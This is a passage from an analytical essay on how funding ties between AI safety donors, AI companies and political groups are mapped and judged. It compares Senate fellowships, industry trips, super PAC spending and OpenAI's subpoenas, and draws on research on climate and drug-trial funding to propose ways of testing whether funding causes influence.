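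In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) defends looking into the movement's past on similar grounds. He recounts abusive experiments and an interest in race science among the rationalists, and argues that this history matters because former members of the community are now asking the public to trust them about AI. He is right that a request for trust invites questions about character and judgement, but those questions have to be about the people asking for trust. Taking part in the abuse or excusing it gives the public a reason to distrust someone, but merely reading the same forum does not.

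Shared connections also affect how much weight agreement among experts deserves. Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement adds little evidence if that expert would have agreed with the first whatever the facts were. Hubinger's support for Coxon is valuable because he works at the company Coxon criticised, but he previously worked at MIRI, so his support counts for less than support from a colleague who had never taken the danger seriously. The 1,300 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are partly independent because they work for competing companies and see different models, but many of them have probably read the same few authors, and a letter does not record the colleagues who declined to sign. A confidential survey of all the companies' researchers would be better evidence of what people there believe.

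## The same method applied to AI companies and their political groups

If a speaker's connections matter whenever listeners have to take the speaker's word, they matter for the AI industry's allies too. Reporters and advocacy groups have traced money from AI companies and investors to congressional staff, online creators and election campaigns. They used much the same records as the maps of AI safety funding, and their work has many of the same weaknesses.

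### Senate fellows with company funding

Seven weeks after Politico's investigation of Horizon, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had just placed in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Two fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. The others went to Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly and to the Senate Banking Committee.

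The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Over dinner in July 2023, Mundie warned the head of AAAS that its next regular class would not reach Congress until September 2024, too late for the debate on AI. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, to ask for money. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf.

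| | Horizon fellows | AAAS's AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Horizon, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | AAAS, with about 35% from five companies |
| Selection and placement | Horizon chose the fellows, then fellows and offices chose each other | AAAS says the companies had no say in either |
| Disclosure | Names and biographies of fellows, but not the main funder's share of later budgets | Names of the five companies and their combined share |
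| Funder's commercial stake | Indirect, through Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | Direct, since all five companies sell AI or the chips and computing it needs |

Horizon depended more on one funder than the AAAS programme did on any company. If the six fellows cost about the same, the companies' 35% share would pay for roughly two of them, so AAAS could probably have run a smaller programme without the companies. The commercial conflict of interest was much clearer at AAAS, because senators were deciding how to regulate the companies that were helping to pay their staff.

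In both cases the funders' side chose the subject. AAAS had more than 270 other fellows that year, funded mostly by the government, foundations and nonprofits, and it seldom ran fellowships on a single issue. None of the five companies gave to that wider programme. Like Open Philanthropy, the companies could increase the number of AI specialists in the Senate without choosing any of them.

Stretton, the POGO director who had criticised Horizon, objected to the AAAS programme for the same reason. He said people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. But Bordelon's evidence of influence was no better than in October. He wrote that the fellows were "helping shape" how senators approached AI, without identifying any memo or clause they had written. An aide to Wyden replied that the senator sets the direction of the office's technology work.

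Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000 to help launch AAAS's AI fellowship, and Open Philanthropy lists the Horizon fellow in Heinrich's office as a former Nvidia employee. A funding map could accurately link Moskovitz to a programme that OpenAI helped to fund, or Nvidia to a fellowship that Moskovitz paid for. Neither link would show a common plan, because both programmes recruited from the same small field.

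Better disclosure would not remove the conflict. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation openly described two of its technology fellows as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves, who runs a right-of-centre technology policy group, thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. TechCongress, which began with money from Reid Hoffman, went further than disclosure and stopped taking corporate donations. It is also wary of applicants who want to work only on AI.

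### Industry-paid trips

Congressional staff must disclose trips that outside groups pay for, so this kind of tie is easy to establish. Sludge, a news site that covers money in politics, has used the disclosures to show how AI companies reach the people who write bills.

*AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) examines the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit that a Democratic fundraising firm set up in December 2024. The group has taken senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London to visit companies such as Meta, Amazon and Palantir. Of the 15 members of its advisory committee, 12 are current or recent corporate lobbyists. The disclosures cover the travel, but the group has released little about what the aides heard.

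The ITI Institute, which belongs to a trade association for technology companies, flew a dozen aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that two House members published a draft AI bill four days after the aides returned. The draft would stop states from passing new AI rules for three years, which the association had long wanted.

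Nobody writes a 269-page bill in four days, so most of the text must have existed before the trip. The draft would also require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, whereas the association preferred voluntary standards. The trip is more likely to have affected the advice the same aides later had to give on amendments. A reporter could check this by comparing later versions of the bill with what the companies asked for in Austin.

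### Build American AI and Innovation Council Action

Leading the Future is the AI industry's best-known super PAC, a type of political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, which launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes ads in which the super PAC's nonprofit arm urged lawmakers to protect children, jobs and intellectual property with standards that "let US companies win".

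Build American AI has also paid for less visible publicity. Pixel Envy quotes a Wired article by Taylor Lorenz, who learned of the campaign when a marketing agency tried to recruit her. Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat to Americans. According to the Substack article *The Influence Machine*, viewers would have seen what looked like a personal opinion, with no sign of who had paid for it.

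Safety groups such as ControlAI also pay creators, so the objection can't be to payment alone. Hiding the payment is worse, because viewers then have no reason to discount what they hear. A safety group that paid for an unlabelled video would deserve the same criticism.

In November 2026, Model Republic, a publication of a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, found stronger evidence of hidden payments. Its article *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 creators on X who were probably paid to share articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. The creators' links all passed through the same tracking address before reaching the articles. Several clues connect that address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators by the click.

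The tracking links are much better evidence of coordination than a shared donor, because someone who simply liked an article would have no reason to link to it through Urban Legend's system. But the links identify only the marketing company, not the client. One post was labeled an advertisement and named Build American AI. The evidence that a second group, Innovation Council Action, was also a client is that some campaigns promoted articles by its adviser Jordan Schachtel, but another client could have paid for those. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI, so Urban Legend's clients do not all hold the same view of it.

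Innovation Council Action campaigns against AI regulation and often posts videos of David Sacks. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Utah filing that lists three directors, two of them senior executives at Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures. The third appears to be a consultant who looks after Vice President JD Vance's donors. Craft replied that it is not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

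Hashim's article appeared in Transformer, which has safety funding, but anyone can check the filing. The filing establishes a close connection but doesn't show who pays for the group. The group may have less money than its reputation suggests. It promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, but Hashim found no sign that the money had arrived, and the group's own political committee closed without raising or spending anything. Counting the promise as spending in a funding map would repeat the Bull Moose Project's mistake with pledges.

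Schachtel has also mapped the other side. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Sacks shared an article in which Schachtel accused people with strong links to effective altruism of creating the group Humans First to attract conservatives. Schachtel has advised an anti-regulation group with ties to Sacks, though his claim about Humans First could still be right.

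### Who was behind the backlash of September 2026?

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published in Model Republic on September 25, 2026, is the broadest attempt to map the industry's allies. Johnston studied the attacks on safety advocates that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine themes, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR.

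Johnston concluded that a network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had written or amplified much of the material. The network included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and *All-In*, a podcast with links to the White House. All nine themes spiked immediately after the resignation.

The spike is weak evidence of a campaign. Tens of millions of people had just seen Coxon's posts, so critics of AI safety would have had more to say that week whether or not anyone had organised them. Johnston's method of choosing posts is a bigger problem. He searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them most actively, which will turn up professional commentators and political groups in almost any debate.

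As an invented example, suppose industry-linked accounts wrote 6,000 of the 10,000 posts, while people on X wrote two million hostile posts about AI safety in the same weeks. The industry accounts would have written only 0.3% of the hostile posts, though they might still have reached most of the audience if they had the most followers. Johnston would need a random sample of hostile posts, weighted by how many people saw each one, to say who was "primarily responsible". He would also need people to check a sample of the AI tools' sorting by hand.

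Johnston is careful in other respects. He writes that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism", including the well-funded safety groups. He also acknowledges heavy posting that a theory of industry control doesn't easily explain, by commentators with no known industry ties. They include Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

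The publisher has an interest in the result. Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for more openness from AI companies and clashed with OpenAI in 2025. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, describes him as its only employee and quotes him as saying it took in less than $75,000 the previous year. An expensive secret campaign is unlikely on that income, but the figure doesn't show who the donors are, and the group may have grown since. The same standard of disclosure should apply to Johnston's sources of income as to Weiss-Blatt's.

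Model Republic's headlines can also go further than its evidence. In April 2026, its *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reported that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" a news site with AI-written articles and a reporter who seemed not to exist. The article stressed links to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC, but consulting firms have many clients. Calling the super PAC, Leading the Future, "OpenAI's" is also inaccurate, since its money came from Brockman and other individuals and firms.

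### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI tried to trace its critics' funding through subpoenas. Elon Musk was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company, and OpenAI suspected that some of the nonprofits that opposed the change were working with him. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project.

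The requests went well beyond Musk. According to Field, OpenAI asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources, the dates and amounts of donations, and any documents about OpenAI's governance. It asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to be more open about safety. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called this intimidation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit, that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that delivering a subpoena through a sheriff was normal. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, also defended the effort as a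 way to expose conflicts of interest.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because he owned a competing company and Encode had filed a brief against the restructuring in his lawsuit. A news item on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says that Encode had also received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. Calvin says that Musk does not fund Encode and has never spoken to its staff. Both statements can be true, because the tie is through another organisation and does not show who directed Encode's work.

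thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reprints a thread in which Calvin himself allowed that a subpoena about funders and contact with Musk might have been in good faith. The demand for Encode's discussions of SB 53 is harder to justify, since they had little to do with Musk's lawsuit and largely concerned how a small nonprofit had helped pass a law that affected OpenAI. The judge seemed to share the concern about scope, and said in August that the court was reconsidering part of the evidence-gathering it had allowed OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

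Subpoenas also burden their targets in ways that an ordinary funding map does not. Encode, which had three employees, avoided thousands of dollars in legal fees only because lawyers worked for free. Johnston said that every insurer he approached afterwards refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one of them because of the dispute. Donors who expect a powerful company to obtain their names may stop giving, even if they have nothing to hide.

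### What each side has spent

The best figures for comparing the two sides come from the 2026 election campaign. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in mid-October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million. Two days later, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against one candidate, New York assemblyman Alex Bores. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives figures for all AI-focused super PACs as of November 6.

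| Type of money | Groups that favour AI regulation | AI companies, investors and allied groups |
|---|---|---|
| Election spending, to mid-October 2026 | $48 million | $28.4 million (Leading the Future and affiliates) |
| Super PAC spending, to November 6, 2026 | $44.4 million | $27.9 million |
| Registered lobbying, 2025 and 2026 | No separate figure for AI | No separate figure for AI |
| Grants, 2025 | $351 million (Coefficient Giving, for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding) | No comparable total |
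| Grants, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected (Coefficient Giving) | At least $1 billion planned (OpenAI Foundation, all causes) |

The November figures are lower than the October ones, so the two rows must count different things. Gage includes only super PACs' independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against candidates without their involvement. The October figure for the safety side also includes donations from individuals.

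On either count, the groups that favour regulation spent more, but the other side raised more. *The Influence Machine* reports that Leading the Future received more than $140 million in contributions and commitments. By October, the group's spending and remaining funds totalled only about $50 million. Some of the rest may have gone to Build American AI, and some never arrived because Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

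The names of the two columns also leave out a good deal. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the largest network of safety PACs, so a map sorted by funding source would have to put that network with the AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a Public First Action project to support Republicans who back guardrails, so the network isn't simply a Democratic operation.

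Gage also classifies two groups in the first column, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, as populists who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. Curi, however, calls Guardrails Alliance an AI safety group. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million, so a large share of the total could depend on which classification is used.

Alliance for a Better Future is even harder to classify. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) described it as a coalition that wanted "common-sense" guardrails. But Gage counts it as an ally of Leading the Future, and reports that it spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates.

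No one can fill the lobbying row from the public record, because organisations report their lobbying spending as a single sum for all issues. A bank's report, for example, does not separate AI from interest rates. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* instead counted 3,410 hirings of lobbyists for AI-related issues in 2023, 85% of them by corporations or allied trade groups. The hirings involved 2,136 people, because several clients often hire the same lobbyist. Organisations that lobbied on AI spent $957 million on federal lobbying that year, but that total covers every issue they lobbied on.

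Technology companies accounted for only a fifth of the hirings, and many of the rest were by carmakers, insurers and hospitals with their own concerns, so the corporate majority doesn't measure opposition to safety rules. Still, the majority suggests that comparing only grants and election spending misses a kind of influence in which companies have a large advantage.

Counting grants causes the opposite distortion. Comparing the $1 billion in Sacks's charge, which Fortune reported, with Leading the Future's $28 million would mean comparing laboratory budgets with spending on campaign advertisements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. The foundation's grants therefore belong on a map of the industry, even when they pay for work unrelated to AI policy.

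### Treating both sides' ties alike

A simple test of an argument from a funding map is to substitute a different funder. If a tie to Coefficient Giving is enough to discredit a think tank, an equally close tie to OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz must be enough too.

Wang's article on *Pacing the Frontier* fails this test unless Wang would also accept some much larger claims. If a 2016 conference talk is evidence that Page Hedley was part of a plan, two Craft executives on a three-person board are much stronger evidence that Sacks controls Innovation Council Action. Anyone who accepts Craft's explanation that its employees joined in a personal capacity should be at least as willing to believe that Hedley spoke for himself. Bass would similarly have to conclude that senators should ignore any fellow whose salary comes partly from Nvidia.

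Readers who found Johnston's network of accounts convincing should consider that the same method, with keywords such as "extinction" and "superintelligence", would very probably also turn up a network of Coefficient Giving's grantees.

Judging both sides' ties by the same standard still allows some ties to count more than others. A current directorship is stronger evidence than an old speech, and a hidden payment is worse than a published grant. The standard also doesn't settle whether readers should take both sides' ties seriously or neither's. Johnston writes that the accusation of a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much", but even if he is right, the safety funders still have to answer it.

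### Does it matter whether the funder wants profit?

Many people would object to treating company money and safety donations alike. They would argue that a company fighting a safety rule is protecting its income, while a donor who pays for safety research gets nothing back and is acting on a belief about what is true. On this view, company money deserves more suspicion even when the ties look identical on a funding map.

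Likelihood ratios show what is right about the argument. Suppose a proposed rule would cost a company $1 billion. The company would probably oppose it either way, with perhaps a 95% chance if the rule is foolish and a 90% chance if it is wise. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the company's opposition gives legislators almost no evidence that the rule is foolish. A donor with no money at stake might have a 70% chance of supporting the rule if it is wise and a 40% chance if it is foolish. That ratio is 1.75, so the donor's support is some evidence that the rule is wise.

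But the donor has this advantage only if they respond to evidence. A donor who is 90% likely to support the rule whether it is wise or foolish has a ratio of 1, slightly worse than the company's. People who have spent years and a fortune on a cause can find it very hard to conclude that they were wrong. Their bias is also harder for outsiders to measure than a shareholder's, because a shareholding has a price.

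Commercial interests can change faster. Leading the Future's donors became less willing to pay once the super PAC embarrassed them, and a spokesman for one donor, Ron Conway, said Conway regretted contributing. Companies also know things that outsiders don't. Mundie defended the AAAS fellowship by arguing that good policy requires talking to "people who actually are doing the stuff". He had a point, but a senator can talk to Microsoft's engineers without letting Microsoft help pay the senator's staff.

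Few of the funders are clearly either self-interested or disinterested. Moskovitz owned Anthropic shares while Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, and Anthropic may well believe in the rules it spends money to promote. Andreessen and Horowitz would profit from light regulation, but they may also sincerely believe that AI will bring abundance.

The funder's motive matters most when the funder is speaking, and much less to people who depend on the money. A Senate fellow who hopes to work at Google has a reason not to annoy the company, and one who hopes for a job funded by Coefficient Giving has just as strong a reason not to annoy that donor, however good its intentions.

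## Testing whether funding changed what organisations say or what governments do

A fellow or think tank with a reason to please a funder may write what they would have written without the money. Testing whether a grant made a difference requires a comparison, such as the same organisation before and after the grant, or similar organisations with and without one. A funding map has neither, so it can't separate the effect of a grant from the funder's choice of like-minded groups or from events that influenced everyone. Researchers who study climate politics and drug trials have worked on these problems for years.

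### Climate politics

The sociologist Robert Brulle mapped the funding of groups opposed to climate policy, roughly as Weiss-Blatt later did for AI safety. *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014) examined the finances of 91 organisations from 2003 to 2010 and traced $558 million in grants from 140 foundations. The groups' combined income averaged just over $900 million a year. Some press reports described this as a billion dollars a year for climate denial, although most of the groups worked on many other subjects. Brulle also found that traceable money from ExxonMobil and the Koch family's foundations fell after 2007, while grants through Donors Trust, which conceals the original donor, rose. His careful mapping shows that the groups were connected to their funders and depended on them to some extent, but the study was not designed to show whether the money changed what anyone said.

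In *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, Farrell (2015) charted 164 organisations and the 4,556 people with ties to them. He also collected 40,785 documents that the organisations had published on climate change from 1993 to 2013. He used tax records to identify which groups had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations, then compared each group's documents with news articles, presidential statements and speeches in Congress from the same year.

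Farrell turned each text into a list of numbers describing its vocabulary. The similarity of texts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their lists, A·B ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖), which runs from 0 for no similarity to 1 for the same pattern of words. Average similarity to the news was between 0.15 and 0.25. Groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money scored about 0.03 higher than other groups, after he allowed for their type, age, assets, place in the network and the year. Being an advocacy organisation made more than twice as much difference. Similarity to speeches in Congress did not noticeably grow over the period.

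Funded and unfunded groups experienced the same events, so those events are a poor explanation for the gap between them. Selection is still a good explanation, because ExxonMobil may have preferred groups that already knew how to get into the papers. Farrell recorded funding as a single yes or no for the whole period, so he could not compare a group's texts before and after its first grant. He also found that funded groups were more central in the network, but that the amount they received made no difference to how central they were. He took this to mean that a grant marks entry into an inner circle. If so, the grant may be a sign of influence the group already had.

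Farrell's companion paper, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), comes closer to testing whether funded groups wrote differently. The World Economic Forum (2015) reports that some themes became more dominant among the groups with corporate money, including the claims that climate change is cyclical and that carbon dioxide is beneficial. A change over time is better evidence than a difference at one moment, because a fixed trait of the funded groups can't explain it. Funders could still have picked groups that were already shifting towards these themes.

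In a hostile review, Philanthropy Daily questioned Farrell's choice of organisations, 118 of which came from Brulle. Farrell's list included the Capital Research Center, which later reported Jacob Coxon's scholarship. The objection would be serious for an estimate of a movement's size, but it matters less for a comparison between funded and unfunded groups on the same list.

Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, studied specific claims rather than broad themes. They trained a model on 87,178 hand-labelled paragraphs, then used it to classify about 4.6 million paragraphs from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs. Matching the think tanks with Brulle's funding data left only 14 cases.

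Among those 14, a think tank that got ten percentage points more of its money from ten key donors devoted about four points more of its claims to attacking climate scientists and campaigners, two points more to denying that warming is real, human-made or harmful, and six points fewer to attacking climate policies. These differences are closer to one finding than three, because the shares have to add up to 100%. With 14 cases, one or two unusual think tanks could also account for much of the pattern.

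The same study shows how much events affect what think tanks say. The claim that climate policies are harmful rose to more than 40% of their claims in the second quarter of 2009, when the House passed a bill to cap emissions. Anyone who studies AI groups will have the same difficulty separating the effects of funding from those of events. Papers about AI systems escaping human control would presumably have multiplied after the attack on Hugging Face, whoever was paying for them.

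### Drug trials

Funding's effect is easier to study in medicine, because researchers can compare the results of trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 in every 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would.

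Poor methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were better at concealing from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence about results as moderate in quality and the evidence about conclusions as low.

Drugs may look better in trials funded by their makers because companies choose to sponsor trials of drugs that work. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of psychiatric drugs in which different sponsors had tested the same combination of drugs. For example, the antidepressant Effexor appeared more effective than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, its maker, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker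 or marketer sponsored the trial. Oostrom also found that companies do test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones, so selection explains part of the association found in earlier research.

Most of the remaining effect arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was also smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

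Coefficient Giving is a foundation with no drug to sell, so we shouldn't expect its funding to have a 49% effect. But the finding about publication suggests that looking only at published reports could miss a funder's influence. A think tank could publish only honest work and still please its funder by withholding anything the funder would dislike.

### Shared directors

Funding maps also show people who sit on the boards of two organisations. Sociologists call such a link an interlocking directorate and have long argued over whether it matters. *What Do Interlocks Do?* (Mizruchi, 1996) reviews the research and answers critics who asked, in effect, "so what?" *Director Interlocks* (2010), a University of Oregon teaching handout, lists what a shared director may indicate: one company's control of another, collusion, information gathering, or an accidental link through a third party.

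One way to tell these apart is to see whether two companies replace the link between them when a director dies or retires, as they should if they need it. According to the handout, most pairs do not replace it immediately, which suggests that few links served a purpose specific to that pair.

The same test applies to the ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. When Luke Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board, the company announced Jay Kreps, a software executive, as a new director, and no one from Open Philanthropy took the seat. Nor did anyone from RAND replace Jason Matheny on Anthropic's trust. This counts against the idea that either seat was a permanent means of control, but these are only two cases, and colleagues can keep talking after one of them leaves a board.

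The effect of a shared director also depends on the rest of the network. Chu and Davis (2016) found that the network of American company boards had become too sparse to have a cohesive inner circle, and in their simulations it was less able to unify companies politically. AI safety is a small field with a few dominant funders, so its network may resemble the older, denser board network more than today's. That density makes a single tie weak evidence of coordination, but it may also help opinions spread.

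### Research on the AI safety community

The best-known academic work on that spread, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), is descriptive. They studied online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and that its members carry these into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

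On this account, a student may read a book, find a forum, enter a competition and take a job, and at each step meet people who take the danger of AI seriously. The researchers think the FTX Future Fund's grants strengthened and expanded the community, but they did not set out to measure how large it would have been without the grants, and they had no comparison group from which to estimate this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) builds on their work and proposes that researchers document their methods and expose their claims to outside testing, partly because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. These practices would be useful whether or not the funding had distorted anything.

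The study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday whose editors had a similar complaint about the AI industry. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their view that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also points to technology companies' payments to academics, and criticises a prominent policy proposal because some of its authors had not disclosed conflicts of interest. These payments and conflicts are good reasons for disclosure, but they don't show that company money changed the proposal, just as the maps of safety funding don't show that funding changed what organisations said.

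Nobody appears to have published a causal study of whether safety funding changed what AI organisations write, what their staff tell legislators or which policies they support. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) describes a collection of AI safety papers, from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, that could provide some of the material for such a study. A researcher could link these papers to grant records, as Farrell did with climate texts, and compare each group's papers before and after its first large grant.

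Funding notices would help less than they seem to. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), RAND names ten donors or advisers to donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Tallinn, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. The notice describes the pooled income of the RAND centre that did the work, so readers can't tell from it whether Tallinn's money made the paper possible.

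A version of Oostrom's design would be even harder, because it would require an organisation with quite different donors that had studied the same problem. MIRI's paper on enforcing a ban on AI research deals with a closely related question, but Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have also funded MIRI.

### Licensing, SB 1047 and the attempts to block state laws

Whether a law passes is a single observation, and nobody can know what legislators would have done without the funded groups. Still, three fights over AI policy give some idea of how much those groups achieved.

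The critics in Politico's 2023 investigation worried most about federal licensing. Jeff Alstott of RAND and Paul Scharre of CNAS both wanted it, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed it in September 2023. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already recommended licences in May, in testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee, so Blumenthal hardly needed a fellow to suggest the idea.

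Congress did not pass a licensing law, and President Biden's executive order, to which RAND contributed, did not require licences. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer published a plan for AI legislation with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, all three of whom had taken Horizon fellows. The plan called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. It did not propose licensing, so if the fellows' purpose was to obtain licences, they failed even with the senators who employed them. A fellow might have influenced the plan's recommendation for work on the likelihood and risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

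Safety groups were far more directly involved in SB 1047, the California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. In California, an outside group can openly sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode and an economic policy group all sponsored SB 1047, so their influence on the text doesn't have to be inferred from grants.

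It is less certain that the grants were necessary. Wiener had introduced an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, so he might have pursued it with other allies, though perhaps with a weaker campaign. The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capitalists and several Democrats in Congress.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Encode sponsored both bills, and safety funders paid for advocacy in both years, so their money alone can't explain why one bill failed and the other became law.

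The change in the bills' content is a better explanation. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised openness. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it, and Anthropic then endorsed the bill. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, also co-wrote the proposal that *Pitfalls* criticises for undisclosed conflicts. A critic could therefore draw a map linking SB 53 to the technology industry as easily as one linking it to Moskovitz. The safety groups probably helped keep attention on the subject between the two bills, but they got a much milder law than they first wanted.

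The safety groups got what they wanted in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. This is weak evidence of their influence, because many others wanted the same thing. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, and Senator Marsha Blackburn was concerned about children and Tennessee's musicians. Given that margin, the Senate would very probably have removed the ban even if no safety group had existed.

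Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. David Sacks had pushed for the order, and AI companies and investors had wanted national rules for some time. But Sacks held an official post and Trump had long preferred light regulation, so the order doesn't prove that industry money bought a policy, just as the Senate vote doesn't prove that safety money did.

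### A study of Horizon's congressional offices

Congressional fellowships offer a better chance to measure influence, because they begin on a known date and many offices never host a fellow. A researcher could compare what offices did before and during a Horizon fellowship with what similar offices without a fellow did over the same months.

Most of the data are public:

- Horizon's announcements and biographies give fellows' names and hosts, and often their dates.
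- Congress.gov lists bills, amendments and cosponsors.
- Hearing transcripts, letters and press releases show which problems an office raised and which remedies it favoured.
- House and Senate pay records help to show which offices already employed a technology specialist.

Coders who did not know which offices had fellows would sort each action by subject, such as catastrophic risk, export controls, jobs, privacy or bias, and by the remedy proposed. The researcher would publish the coding rules and the main comparison before collecting any results. Otherwise, a researcher could choose the outcome that best supported a case for or against Horizon.

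Suppose that offices with fellows go from an average of two actions a year on catastrophic risk to seven, while similar offices without fellows go from two to five:

| | Year before | Fellowship year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with a Horizon fellow | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| Similar offices without one | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | +2 |

A funding map would show only the seven actions. Judging by the comparison offices, three of the five additional actions would probably have happened anyway, because of the news or the legislative calendar, so the fellow's estimated effect is two actions. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between offices and of events that affect all offices equally.

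This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful here. An office that asks for an AI fellow has probably just decided to do more about AI, so comparing it with ordinary offices would exaggerate the fellow's effect. The best comparison would be with offices that interviewed Horizon fellows but ended up without one, and only Horizon has a list of those. If Horizon refused to share it, the researcher could match offices by party, chamber, committees and earlier work on AI, but the result would be less convincing.

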